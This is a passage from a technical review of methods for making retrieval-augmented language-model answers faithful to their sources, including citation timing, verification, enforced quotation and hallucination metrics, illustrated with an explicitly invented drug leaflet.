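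The most direct comparison of when to add citations favours adding them later. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods that produce text and citations in one pass with four that attach or check citations in a second pass. Two university library staff rated 100 outputs for each method and dataset. The cited sources backed every claim in 78% of outputs from the two-pass methods and 69% of those from the one-pass methods. However, 37% of two-pass outputs and 41% of one-pass outputs contained a citation that was made up or pointed outside the reference collection. These error rates are high, but almost all the methods ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and the averages include methods that had no retrieved text to work from.

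The one-pass methods did better where precision mattered most. On FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking, the best one-pass result for citation correctness, which combines precision and recall, was 94%, against 75% for two passes. But coverage, which Saxena and colleagues define as the share of the reference citations that appear in the output, was only 27%, against 74% for two passes. These definitions are hard to reconcile, because coverage sounds the same as recall, and a recall of 27% would limit correctness to about 43%. The researchers recommend two passes for high-stakes uses and one pass for strict checking of individual claims.

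None of this counts against choosing evidence first, because a model that adds citations as it writes has not necessarily selected its evidence beforehand, and the eight methods did not include *Attribute First, then Generate*. Choosing evidence first reduces fact-checking time, which is a good reason to prefer it when a person will do the checking.

### Checking an answer before release

Few readers will follow every citation, so a system can run its own check and hold back an answer that fails. Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, call this task Answering with Faithfulness. Given a question q and passages P, the system M returns a pair,

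M(q, P) = (a, v),

where a is the answer and v is a prediction of whether the passages support it, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If v is 0, the system uses a fallback instead of showing the answer.

Precision and recall measure the model and the check together. Precision is the share of answers the check marks as faithful that the passages do support. Recall is the number of those supported answers divided by the number of questions the passages could have answered. Suppose the passages can answer 80 out of 100 questions, and the model writes a faithful answer to 72 of them. The check marks 60 answers as faithful and is right about 54. Precision is 54/60, or 90%, and recall is 54/80, or 67.5%. Recall drops if the model writes poor answers or the check rejects good ones.

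Filice and colleagues tested six open models on three sets of short factual questions, one of them biomedical. Checking the finished answer against the passages worked better than asking beforehand whether the passages contained an answer. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the combined F1 was 72.5 for checking afterwards and 68.3 for checking beforehand, but with Llama 3 70B the scores were closer, at 70.8 and 70.2. Telling Qwen to reply "DONT KNOW" when the passages lacked the answer scored 71.8, so for large models the separate check adds little on average. Its main advantage is an adjustable threshold, which a medical service could raise to let through fewer unsupported answers, though it would also refuse more questions.

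They also tried three fallbacks: abstaining, passing the question to a larger and more expensive model, and having the same model answer again from memory, without the passages. Answering from memory improved overall accuracy by 8.1% for Qwen and 10.4% for Llama 70B on the biomedical questions, only half of which could be answered from the passages. It brought little or no improvement for most models on the other two sets, where about four in five questions had a relevant passage.

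Answering from memory is an odd remedy for unfaithfulness, though, because it replaces an answer that the passages don't support with one that has no source. More of the answers are right, but the reader has nothing to check them against. For a drug dose or a court case, abstaining or giving the same passages to a stronger model fits the argument for checked answers much better.

These experiments used questions with one short answer contained in a single passage, so an extractive system could have handled them too. Filice and colleagues left out longer answers partly because a passage may support only part of an answer, which a single 0 or 1 can't express. Long sources are also hard to check in practice. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a checker for a working RAG service and found that large language models can read a long document but are too slow and costly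 for live use. Small checkers are fast but have to cut off part of a long document, and they often miss the evidence there.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

A long answer with one bad claim may still be worth showing if the system can fix that claim. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three ways of doing so. They started with 2,700 model outputs from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A detector flagged 916 of the outputs, and software split these into 7,926 claims. A verifier then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and 3,014 scored below the cut-off of 0.50.

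One version of the system deleted all of those claims. Another tried to replace each one with the most similar piece of source text, and deleted it if the replacement failed a further check. The third asked a language model to rewrite the claim. If the rewrite failed, it tried replacement and then deletion. For example, in the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", the source supports the possible 15-year sentence but not the date. Deletion removes both details. Replacement gives "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and the rewrite is "She could face 15 years in prison."

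Three language models then judged every version of every answer. The table shows the share of answers in which each judge found at least one hallucination.

| Treatment | Claims kept | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

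All three judges ranked the treatments in the same order, with deletion best and rewriting worst, though in Llama's results the difference between replacing and rewriting was small enough to be chance. The size of the effect varied widely between judges, with deletion reducing the hallucination rate by 39 percentage points in Qwen's results and by 4 in Gemma's. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.072 to 0.481, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before any repair, the judges found hallucinations in 74% to 98% of the flagged answers that people had marked as clean. The order of the treatments is probably reliable, but the exact percentages probably aren't.

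Even by the most favourable judge's count, more than half of the outputs still contained a hallucination after the system deleted every claim it doubted. This is weak support for the idea that checks can make generated answers safe, but it may be too pessimistic. The judges were clearly too quick to find fault, and 578 of the 916 outputs were descriptions written from structured data, which proved the hardest kind to repair. On the 134 outputs that answered questions, deletion lowered Qwen's rate from 87.3% to 38.8%.

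The checks also led to many unnecessary edits. Among the claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the human markings, the verifier caught 86% of the unsupported ones, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that people had marked as clean. Some of those edits may have removed errors that the people missed, and others must have damaged sound answers, but the data can't distinguish the two. The detector also missed 203 outputs with marked hallucinations, so the system never tried to repair them.

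This kind of test favors deletion, because a system can keep lowering its hallucination rate by removing more of the answer. Mulakkayala and colleagues therefore also measured how much text survived, but that measure can count irrelevant text as retained content. In one restaurant description, the verifier rejected the claim "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." The system replaced it with a complaint from the source that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The replacement counted as retained content because it was a real quotation of about the right length, even though it doesn't describe the ambiance. No one rated the repaired answers for completeness, fluency or helpfulness, so the experiment does not show which of the three treatments a reader would prefer.

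## The case for written answers with enforced quotations

Some designers let a language model write the answer but want a guarantee that every quotation in it comes from the source. Such an answer to the velmorin question might read: No more than one tablet a day, because adults with severe kidney disease "must not take more than 200 mg a day" and each tablet "contains 200 mg of velmorin". The model has done the division, using two figures quoted from the leaflet.

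Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) argue in *SEMQA* that quotations make answers much easier to check. The reader mostly has to check that a quotation isn't out of context, and doesn't have to match a paraphrase to the source claim by claim.

A quotation only helps if it is real. Invented words in quotation marks are arguably worse than a bad paraphrase, because the marks imply that the words don't need checking, and lawyers have already submitted such quotations to courts. Asking or training a model to quote makes real quotations more likely. A system can guarantee them by having software copy the words from a place the model points to, or by preventing the model from writing anything between quotation marks that isn't in the source.

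### Asking or training a model to quote

Schuster and colleagues at Google call their format semi-extractive. The model copies names and core facts from several sources, marks each copied span with brackets and a source number, and writes the words in between. They needed a rule about what to copy because a model that only maximized copying would paste all the passages together, and one that aimed only for brevity and fluency would write nothing.

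Their dataset, QuoteSum, contains 4,009 such answers to 1,376 questions. People wrote them with a tool that copied the spans and recorded the source of each. A model that imitates the format has no such tool, so it can change the words inside the brackets or leave facts outside them. When Google's PaLM 2 was asked who plays the Beast in *Beauty and the Beast*, it quoted the actors' names but wrote the years of the productions without quoting them.

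In a user study, raters compared semi-extractive answers from PaLM 2 with freely worded answers that carried citations. The semi-extractive answers scored slightly lower for fluency but clearly higher for correctness and for how helpful their attributions were. Raters also needed less than half as much time per word to assess them, although the answers were generally longer, so the time saved per answer was smaller. Semi-extractive answers written by people received almost perfect fluency scores, which suggests that the lower fluency came from the model rather than the format.

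Developers can also train a model to quote more. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025) did this for answers from memory, with no documents in the input. They measured quoting with a score called QUIP, the percentage of all 25-character sequences in an answer that also occur in a trusted collection, here Wikipedia. The phrase "won the award a record six times" has 32 characters, so it contains eight such sequences.

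The model writes several answers to the same question. Software then picks two of similar length, and training makes the model more likely to produce the one that quotes more. This raised the average QUIP score of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, from 34.9 to 54.5 on questions typed into Google, and from 25.7 to 59.2 when the model had to continue a Wikipedia passage. When asked who had won the most NBA MVP awards, the original model named LeBron James, while the trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar in an answer that partly quoted Wikipedia. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 54.2% to 61.8%, while the share of informative ones fell from 92.0% to 89.5%.

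None of this guarantees that any particular quotation is accurate. After training, almost half of the sequences in the answers to the Google questions had no match in Wikipedia. Zhang, Marone and colleagues acknowledge that QUIP doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones. Matching sequences can also come from different articles, so an answer could score 100 even if it combines them into a statement that no article makes.

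### Letting software fetch the words

A language model can't alter a quotation that it never writes. *Deterministic Quoting* (Yeung) describes a healthcare system in which the model only chooses which part of the source to quote. Ordinary software looks that part up in a database and displays it on a blue background, which readers can take as a sign that the words are genuine. Comparing a finished quotation with the source gives the same certainty that the model hasn't changed the text, so the software developer Simon Willison (2024) went a little too far in calling the database lookup the only way to be certain.

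Building such a system by hand takes complicated code, as Willison later noted, but some companies now offer it ready-made. Anthropic's *Citations*, the developer documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes one version. Software first splits each document into sentences. The model then writes its answer, with references to those sentences alongside its claims. The references follow a fixed format, so the software can convert each one into a position in the document and the text there.

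The example in the documentation uses a two-sentence document, "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When asked about the colours, the model writes "the grass is green", and the software attaches the source sentence and its position, characters 0 to 20. The two texts are almost identical, but the model composed the answer, and only the attached sentence is guaranteed to be a copy of the source.

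Anthropic promised in an earlier version of its documentation that every citation would contain a valid pointer to the documents provided. The company also reports that, in its own tests, the feature produced citations with higher precision and recall than prompting the model for them did. But a valid pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence. If the model wrote "no more than three tablets a day" and pointed to the kidney limit, the software would display the sentence that contradicts the answer. Anthropic's current instructions also tell developers to check that each value they ask for has a citation, because the system doesn't guarantee one.

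Fetching whole sentences also keeps the quotation from leaving out the words "with severe kidney disease" in the middle of the sentence about the limit, which could happen if the model chose where to start and stop. The quotation can still leave out the warning about dialysis, which is in the next sentence. Developers who want shorter quotations have to cut the documents into smaller pieces themselves.

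### Permitting only words that continue a real span

In constrained decoding, software blocks a language model from producing any next word that breaks a set rule. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) use it to enforce quotations in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Part of the team works at Airbus Protect, and the work was motivated by aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow approved manuals and a paraphrase may make a procedure invalid. Their method, Constrained Hybrid Decoding, marks quotations with square brackets.

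1. The model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket.
2. Software works out which words may come next. Straight after the bracket, any word in the retrieved passages will do. From then on, a word qualifies only if everything since the bracket, with that word added, is a continuous stretch of at least one passage.
3. The model scores every word in its vocabulary as usual. The software leaves the scores of the permitted words and the closing bracket alone and replaces all the others with minus infinity.
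4. The model picks its next word using the new scores. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until it picks the closing bracket, and then it writes freely again.

If l(v) is the model's score for a word v and F is the set of permitted words, the new score is

l′(v) = l(v) if v is in F or is the closing bracket, and −∞ otherwise.

The probability of a word is proportional to exp(l′(v)), so a score of minus infinity gives it no chance at all. The model can't end its answer inside the brackets, and if the passage runs out, the software closes them. (Strictly, all this happens with tokens and not whole words.)

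One of the test questions asks on what date the Space Race began. Suppose the passage is "The Space Race began on August 2, 1955. The United States had announced its own satellite plans on July 29." The model has written "The Space Race began on [August" and gives the next word these made-up scores:

| Next word | Score | Chance without the rule | Chance with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "1955" | 4.0 | 57.5% | 0% |
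| "2," | 3.5 | 34.9% | 88.1% |
| closing bracket | 1.5 | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| "July" | 1.0 | 2.9% | 0% |

Without the rule, the model would most likely write "August 1955", which sounds plausible but isn't in the passage. The rule allows only one word after "August", which is "2,". The model still has a 12% chance of closing the brackets too early and quoting just "August".

After the brackets, the reference answer continues with "when the Soviet Union announced it would also launch a satellite". The rule doesn't apply to those words, so the model could instead write that the Soviet Union launched a satellite that day, which it did not do until 1957, and the date in brackets would still be an exact quotation.

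### What the test found

Signé and colleagues measure accuracy of quotation with what they call extraction faithfulness accuracy:

EFA = (quoted spans that appear word for word in a passage supplied for the question) / (all quoted spans).

They tested three small open models on four datasets. MedMCQA and MESAQA are medical, QuoteSum covers general knowledge, and they made SEMAeroSQuAD from SQuAD questions about aviation and space. In the main test, the model received only the passages that belonged to the question. The table compares the EFA when the prompt only asked for quotations in brackets, in the style of *SEMQA*, with the EFA when the rule was enforced.

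| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo | Qwen3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedMCQA | 0.736 → 0.999 | 0.628 → 0.981 | 0.964 → 1.000 |
| MESAQA | 0.795 → 1.000 | 0.371 → 0.992 | 0.624 → 1.000 |
| QuoteSum | 0.867 → 1.000 | 0.793 → 0.984 | 0.939 → 0.998 |
| SEMAeroSQuAD | 0.962 → 1.000 | 0.763 → 0.983 | 0.958 → 1.000 |

The worst case was Mistral Nemo on MESAQA, where almost two thirds of the "quotations" were not in the source. Many invented quotations are hard to spot. For example, one passage about air traffic controllers described a test "open to anyone irrespective of experience". When Qwen3 was only asked to quote, it put "anyone in the general public" in brackets, but with the rule enforced, it quoted "anyone".

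MedMCQA is a weaker test of quoting from medical documents than MESAQA. It consists of multiple-choice questions, and its source passages average about five tokens, no longer than the answers. MESAQA is closer to real use, with passages of about 830 tokens, and two of the three models misquoted most on it.

The rule had much less effect on whether the models quoted the right text. On MedMCQA, the share of quoted spans that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 33.4% to 37.9% with Llama and from 30.9% to 41.5% with Mistral, but fell from 53.3% to 51.4% with Qwen. Averaged over the four datasets, exact match rose by 1.3 points for Llama and 4.3 for Mistral and barely changed for Qwen. When the team added four irrelevant passages to each SEMAeroSQuAD question, Mistral's exact match was lower with the rule (26.0%) than without it (29.9%).

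Enforcing quotations seems to reduce fluency only slightly. On ROUGE-L, which rewards wording shared with a reference answer, the largest drops were about 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Mistral's average score rose. But no readers rated the answers, and Signé and colleagues say that human ratings are still needed.

The loss of speed was greater. On MESAQA, an answer took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds with the rule and 1.6 to 2.5 without it. Signé and colleagues say the delay grows with the number of quotations, but the amount of source text seems to matter too. With Llama, the same SEMAeroSQuAD questions took 0.8 seconds with one passage and 4.2 with five. Signé and colleagues consider a few seconds acceptable in aircraft maintenance, and that is probably acceptable for most medical and legal questions too.

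### Real quotations of the wrong text

Some scores in the table are below 1 even though the rule, when applied, makes an altered quotation impossible. Signé and colleagues trace most of these failures to the way models divide text into tokens. The software applies the rule only when the opening bracket is a token of its own, but a model sometimes produces the bracket and the first letter as one token, as in "[S". The software then misses the bracket, and the model writes the "quotation" freely. Special tokens for starting and ending a quotation should fix that. A model that never opens a bracket and states the fact in its own words is harder to fix, because the rule doesn't apply outside brackets. EFA doesn't count this failure either, since it measures only the text inside them.

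A system can also have a high EFA and still give useless answers. For comparison, Signé and colleagues tested DistilBERT, an older span reader that can only copy. On MedMCQA, 99.6% of its spans were in the source, but only 2.2% matched the reference answer. They also tested NEST, a method that copies from sources mainly to write faster. When asked how many planes had flown without meeting safety rules, it generated a "1", copied another "1" from the passage, and answered 11 instead of 117.

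In the Space Race example, the rule would have let the model start its quotation with "July" and answer "July 29", a genuine quotation but the wrong date. Signé and colleagues accept this limit. Their method guarantees that the words inside the brackets are quoted from the source, but the model still chooses which words to quote.

The rule can even lead a model to quote the wrong span. Suppose a model has correctly worked out the velmorin limit and starts to write "[one tablet a day]", a phrase that isn't in the leaflet. The leaflet follows "one tablet" with "up to three times a day", so the model must either close the brackets or continue with "up". If it continues, the answer presents the ordinary adult dose, word for word, as the father's limit. The example is hypothetical, and a good model would probably close the brackets and write "a day" outside them, but it shows that the rule forces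 the quoted text to match the source regardless of what the model was about to write.

In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that such blocking helps little when a model has to copy long passages exactly. They had three small open models reproduce contract clauses, evidence from scientific articles, computer code and random keys, and counted an output as correct only if it matched the target completely. Without blocking, 51.9% of outputs were correct. With a decoder that blocked every continuation missing from the source, the average was 51.6%. The decoder raised the score on code from 76.9% to 89.4% but scored zero on contracts, partly because the task required each clause to be placed in a data format that isn't in the source.

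The models made two main kinds of mistake. Sometimes they changed something in the middle of a span, such as writing "Ipv" for "IPv" in a key, which blocking can prevent. At other times they continued past the end of the span, and blocking could not stop them because every extra word was in the source. They also sometimes stopped too soon, as when one model ended its account of a laboratory procedure after the first sentence and left out the sentence about the control cells.

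Zhang, Gao and colleagues therefore trained a small add-on, CopyGen, to predict where copying should start and stop. It uses the margin between the model's score for the next source word and its highest score for any other word. Correctly copied words usually have a large positive margin, while mistakes tend to have margins near zero. The add-on learns to raise these small margins when copying should continue and lower them when it should end, and it copies source words as long as the corrected margin stays above zero. Exact matches rose from 51.9% to 70.3%. Adding a fixed amount to every margin barely helped, because the same small margin can mean either a mistake or a correct ending.

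CopyGen also made the models about 15 times faster on average, because it copies many words in one step. The random keys account for much of that speedup, but the models were still about ten times faster on scientific articles. Accurate quotation therefore probably does not have to be as slow as it is with Constrained Hybrid Decoding.

### How often stronger models misquote

Signé and colleagues tested three small models, two of which date from 2024. Their results show that the rule works, but they are weak evidence of how many quotations a leading model would get wrong without it.

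Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, provide better evidence on that. They gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and relevant sections of American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The prompt told each model to follow every clinical claim with a short, word-for-word quotation, but nothing enforced this. Software then compared the quotations with the guidelines, allowing for differences in capital letters and symbols and for omissions marked with an ellipsis. The table shows five of the models.

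| Model | Quotations that passed | Identical to the last character | Claims fully supported by real quotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 94.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 44.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 55.8% | 13.2% |

Eleven of the 14 models had a pass rate of at least 94.5%. The other three were lightweight models, with rates between 66% and 79%, similar to many of the figures for unenforced quotations in the test by Signé and colleagues. Invented quotations thus seem to be largely a weakness of smaller models, at least under these conditions, which were favourable because the questions came from the guidelines and the quotations were short.

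On the contract task in *When Copying Is Hard*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced only 56.0% of the outputs exactly, while 99.2% of its clinical quotations passed. But the contract score also depends on choosing exactly the right clauses and formatting them correctly. Much smaller models scored between 90% and 99% on the same task after training on examples, so most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures without that training probably weren't misquotations.

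GPT-5.4 produced 960 quotations, about four per question, and roughly 25 failed the check. Even at this low rate, a service that answered 10,000 questions would show its users more than 1,000 faulty quotations. The check is simple and fast, and it doesn't require the model's scores, which companies that rent a closed model usually can't access. For a strong model, the easiest way to guarantee that quotations match the source is to check each one after the model writes it and ask for another attempt if it fails.

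Signé and colleagues prefer to enforce accuracy during writing, which avoids repeated attempts. This matters more for a model that fails a third of the time. But when quotations are checked afterwards, a failed one may be a sign that the source doesn't contain what the model is claiming. Constrained decoding removes that sign because it always produces a real span from the source.

The last column of the table is more worrying than the others. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations were real, and 98.0% of its claims had one, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. They partly supported most of the rest. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation confirmed the drug, the dose and the purpose but didn't mention the 12th week.

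A language model judged the support, and it agreed well with two members of the team on a sample of 70 cases. When it searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had received, it found full support for 85.1% of the claims. Most of the missing details were therefore in the source, but Claude Opus 5 had not quoted them. Its long sentences explain part of the problem. Quotations fully supported 59% of its claims under 25 words but only 28% of those with 35 words or more, although GPT-5.4 did better at every length. Fetching the quoted words by software or restricting the decoder would not have helped, since the quotations were already accurate. Telling the models that their quotations had to support every point of a sentence improved the results for most of them but didn't close the gap.

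## How unsupported content is measured, and how far the measures agree

Real quotations fully supported only 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims, according to another language model used as a judge. A different judge might have produced a different percentage. The argument for generated answers depends on checks like this one.

An answer with a single mistake shows how the methods differ. The source is again the invented velmorin leaflet:

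> Each tablet contains 200 mg of velmorin. Adults may take one tablet up to three times a day. Adults with severe kidney disease must not take more than 200 mg a day. Patients on dialysis must not take velmorin.

Suppose a language model writes this answer:

> Each tablet contains 100 mg of velmorin, and adults may take one tablet up to three times a day. Adults with severe kidney disease must not take more than 200 mg a day, and people on dialysis must not take the drug.

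The answer makes four claims, and the one about tablet size is wrong. Someone with severe kidney disease who believed it might take two tablets, twice the limit.

### Comparing words

Exact string matching checks whether a piece of text appears word for word in a source. It determines whether a quotation is real, but it rejects every paraphrase. Here it rejects both the wrong tablet size and the correct warning about dialysis.

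Word overlap is a less strict measure. ROUGE is a family of scores that count the words or word sequences two texts share. The table uses a very simple version, the share of a claim's words that occur anywhere in the leaflet.

| Claim | Supported? | Exact match? | Words found in the leaflet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each tablet contains 100 mg of velmorin | No | No | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Adults may take one tablet up to three times a day | Yes | Yes | 11 of 11 (100%) |
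| Adults with severe kidney disease must not take more than 200 mg a day | Yes | Yes | 14 of 14 (100%) |
| The drug is off limits for anyone on dialysis | Yes | No | 2 of 9 (22%) |

The false claim scores 86%, because the wrong number is only one of its seven words, while the true paraphrase scores 22%. Omitting a "not" can leave the score unchanged. For example, every word of "Patients on dialysis must take velmorin" appears in the leaflet in the same order, although the leaflet says they must not take it.

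*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) compared such scores with human ratings of faithfulness for sentences from news summaries. The correlation for ROUGE-L (1 is perfect, 0 is none) was 0.13 on summaries that stayed close to the article's wording and −0.06 on heavily reworded ones. The score was therefore useless for heavily reworded summaries, which most need checking.

### Questions and entailment

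Durmus and colleagues proposed FEQA, which checks one sentence of the output against the source. Software hides a name or noun phrase in the sentence, and a model turns the rest into a question, such as "How much velmorin does each tablet contain?" An extractive model then answers the question from the source. The score is the average F1 between the hidden phrases and the extractive model's answers.

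For the tablet size, the hidden phrase is "100 mg" and the leaflet's answer is "200 mg". One of the two words matches, so F1 is 0.5. For the dialysis claim, the question might be "For whom is the drug off limits?" The phrases "anyone on dialysis" and "patients on dialysis" share two of their three words, so F1 is 0.67. The true claim now scores slightly higher than the false one.

FEQA's correlation with human ratings was 0.32 on the summaries close to the source and 0.26 on the reworded ones. Those were the best results in the comparison, but they are low. The span reader behaved correctly on 78 of 100 sampled questions. FEQA also can't detect an error that none of its questions covers.

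An entailment model comes closer to testing support directly, because it estimates whether a statement follows from a source text, contradicts it or does neither. But the one in this test did no better than word overlap. Given a report that staff at a hospital in Wrexham were under pressure while ambulances waited outside, it gave a score of 73% to the statement that inspectors had rated a ward "inadequate". Durmus and colleagues suspect that such models had learned to rely on shared words.

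A check that counts only contradictions misses unsupported additions, such as the advice to take velmorin with food. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used a check of this kind, and every retrieval strategy it tested scored between 0.893 and 0.902. The paper attributes these scores to a prompt that told the model to use only the retrieved passages. That may be right, but a check that misses every unsupported addition would also tend to produce high, similar scores.

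### Splitting an answer into claims

Most recent methods first divide an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. *FActScore* (2023) defines the score of an answer y as

f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) · Σ 1[C supports a],

where A_y is the set of atomic facts in the answer, C is the source, and the sum runs over every fact a in A_y. The bracket is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The velmorin answer scores 3/4, or 0.75. A model's overall score is the average over the questions it answers.

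*FActScore* acknowledges that its score measures precision, not recall. A model can raise its score by writing less, and an answer containing only the dialysis warning would score a perfect 1.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, the source doesn't contradict itself, and every fact is equally important. The third is hard to accept for facts about a drug, because a wrong tablet size can do far more harm than a wrong tablet colour.

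The score also depends on how finely the software splits the text. It could split the claim about the ordinary dose into three facts: adults may take velmorin, the dose is one tablet, and they may take up to three doses a day. The same answer would then contain six facts and score 0.83.

SAFE, a later method from Google DeepMind, also splits answers into facts but searches Google for evidence. It therefore measures agreement with the web, so a true statement missing from the leaflet could count as supported.

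### Trained verifiers and word-level detectors

Checking text fact by fact is expensive. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, so comparing each one with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. The paper describes a small verifier, also called MiniCheck, that checks whole sentences without splitting them into facts. It matched GPT-4 at 1/400 of the cost.

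MiniCheck scores a claim against a document and counts the claim as supported if the score is above a threshold, normally 0.5. With several documents, it uses the highest score, so one supporting document is enough.

Much of MiniCheck's ability comes from artificial training examples. GPT-3.5 first splits a claim into atomic facts. GPT-4 then writes two sentences for each fact, so that the fact follows only from both together, and turns all the sentences into a document that supports the claim. Leaving out one sentence produces a nearly identical document that probably doesn't support the claim. MiniCheck trained on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing collection, which enabled it to detect when a single piece of the needed support is missing.

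The paper illustrates the difficulty with an interview about airlines. According to a model's summary, some airlines say they can do nothing about the weather or about labour problems, and experts disagree. In the interview, the expert accepts the point about weather but disagrees about labour. A verifier has to work out that the summary contains four facts and that the interview supports only three of them.

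MiniCheck is designed for claims that a single document can support. A comparison of two drugs based on two leaflets would fail the check unless someone joined the leaflets first. MiniCheck also processes each sentence without the ones before it. If "the drug is off limits for anyone on dialysis" were a separate sentence, MiniCheck would lack the context to identify the drug.

Vectara's verifier, HHEM, is smaller still, with 110 million parameters in its open version. It gives a single score for a source and its summary. Vectara uses it for a public leaderboard that ranks models by the share of their summaries that contain hallucinations. For the velmorin answer, a low score would be right but wouldn't show which of the four claims was wrong.

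LettuceDetect was trained on the human markings in RAGTruth and flags unsupported passages in new answers word by word. Ideally it would highlight only "100". But some errors, such as a missing "severe" in the sentence about kidney disease, leave nothing obvious to highlight.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) notes that LettuceDetect also doesn't return the source passage relevant to the highlighted words, and proposes a checker that does. A person reviewing the answer could then see "200 mg" next to "100 mg" without searching the leaflet.

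### Language models as judges

A general language model can also do the checking when given the source, the answer and instructions. RAGAS, a popular set of tools for testing RAG systems, uses a model to split the answer into claims and judge each one. With other prompts, the model judges the answer as a whole.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested trained verifiers and several prompts on summaries that people had labelled. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound summaries a method accepts and the share of faulty ones it catches. Guessing gives 50%. No method averaged above 78% over four datasets. On FaithBench, a set of summaries chosen because earlier detectors disagreed about them, the best result was 68.8%.

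In its developers' own test, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench. The method gives a judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. The model flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and accepted 176 of the 203 clean ones (87%).

That accuracy applies only to the clearer cases, because Tamber and colleagues set aside 151 of the 750 summaries, about a fifth, in which the annotators had found only questionable or harmless additions. FaithJudge also needs human annotations for the same article, so it suits a fixed test used on many models. It can't check a new answer about velmorin unless people have already annotated other answers drawn from the leaflet.

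### Human ratings of citations

Human raters can recognise a paraphrase or do simple arithmetic, such as dividing a dose by the tablet size, so researchers treat their ratings as the standard for judging other measures. For answers with citations, raters compare each sentence with the passages it cites, and two measures summarise their judgements. Citation precision is the share of citations that support at least one claim in the sentence they accompany. Citation coverage is the share of sentences whose claims are all supported by their citations.

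Suppose the velmorin answer has four citations, one from each claim to the matching sentence in the leaflet. The citation for the tablet size leads to "200 mg", which doesn't support the claim, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. Only the second of the answer's two sentences is fully supported, so coverage is 50%. If each sentence had one citation to the whole leaflet, both citations would support something, and precision would rise to 100% while coverage stayed at 50%. A system can therefore improve its citation precision by citing longer passages, which are harder for the reader to check. Neither measure can detect an omission or a mistake in the leaflet itself.

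Raters also disagree with each other. Durmus and colleagues found that, on average, only about 70% of raters agreed with the majority on heavily reworded summaries. The lowest possible figure for a yes-or-no question is 50%.

### One mistake, three rates

One of the four claims in the velmorin answer is unsupported, and it appears in one of the answer's two sentences. The rate of unsupported content is therefore 25% when counted by claim, 50% by sentence and 100% by answer. All three figures are correct, and published studies use all three units.

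The difference between the rate of unsupported claims and the rate of answers containing them grows with answer length. If every claim independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one. In practice, errors may cluster. Ten unsupported claims could appear in ten different answers or all in one, so converting a rate per claim into a rate per answer requires data on how the errors are distributed.

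A verifier's errors also add up. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared verifiers' estimates with human labels on a set of dialogue summaries. At worst, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated a system's error rate by 12.9 percentage points at the claim level and 29.8 points at the summary level.

### Two checks on Reddit's answers

Reddit Answers is a search feature that uses AI to write answers from users' posts and comments. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited it with 10,000 questions and checked 2,000 atomic claims from its answers. They verified the claims with a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck and with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as a judge.

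Both verifiers compared each claim with three sets of evidence: the comments quoted in the answer, the comments listed as sources but not quoted, and the eight comments most similar to the claim among those the system had retrieved but not shown.

MiniCheck found no support anywhere for 28.8% of the claims, and the judge found none for 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. The overlap covers about four in five of the judge's flags but fewer than one in three of MiniCheck's. Cohen's kappa was 0.42 for the quoted comments and 0.09, close to chance, for the comments that the answer had not shown.

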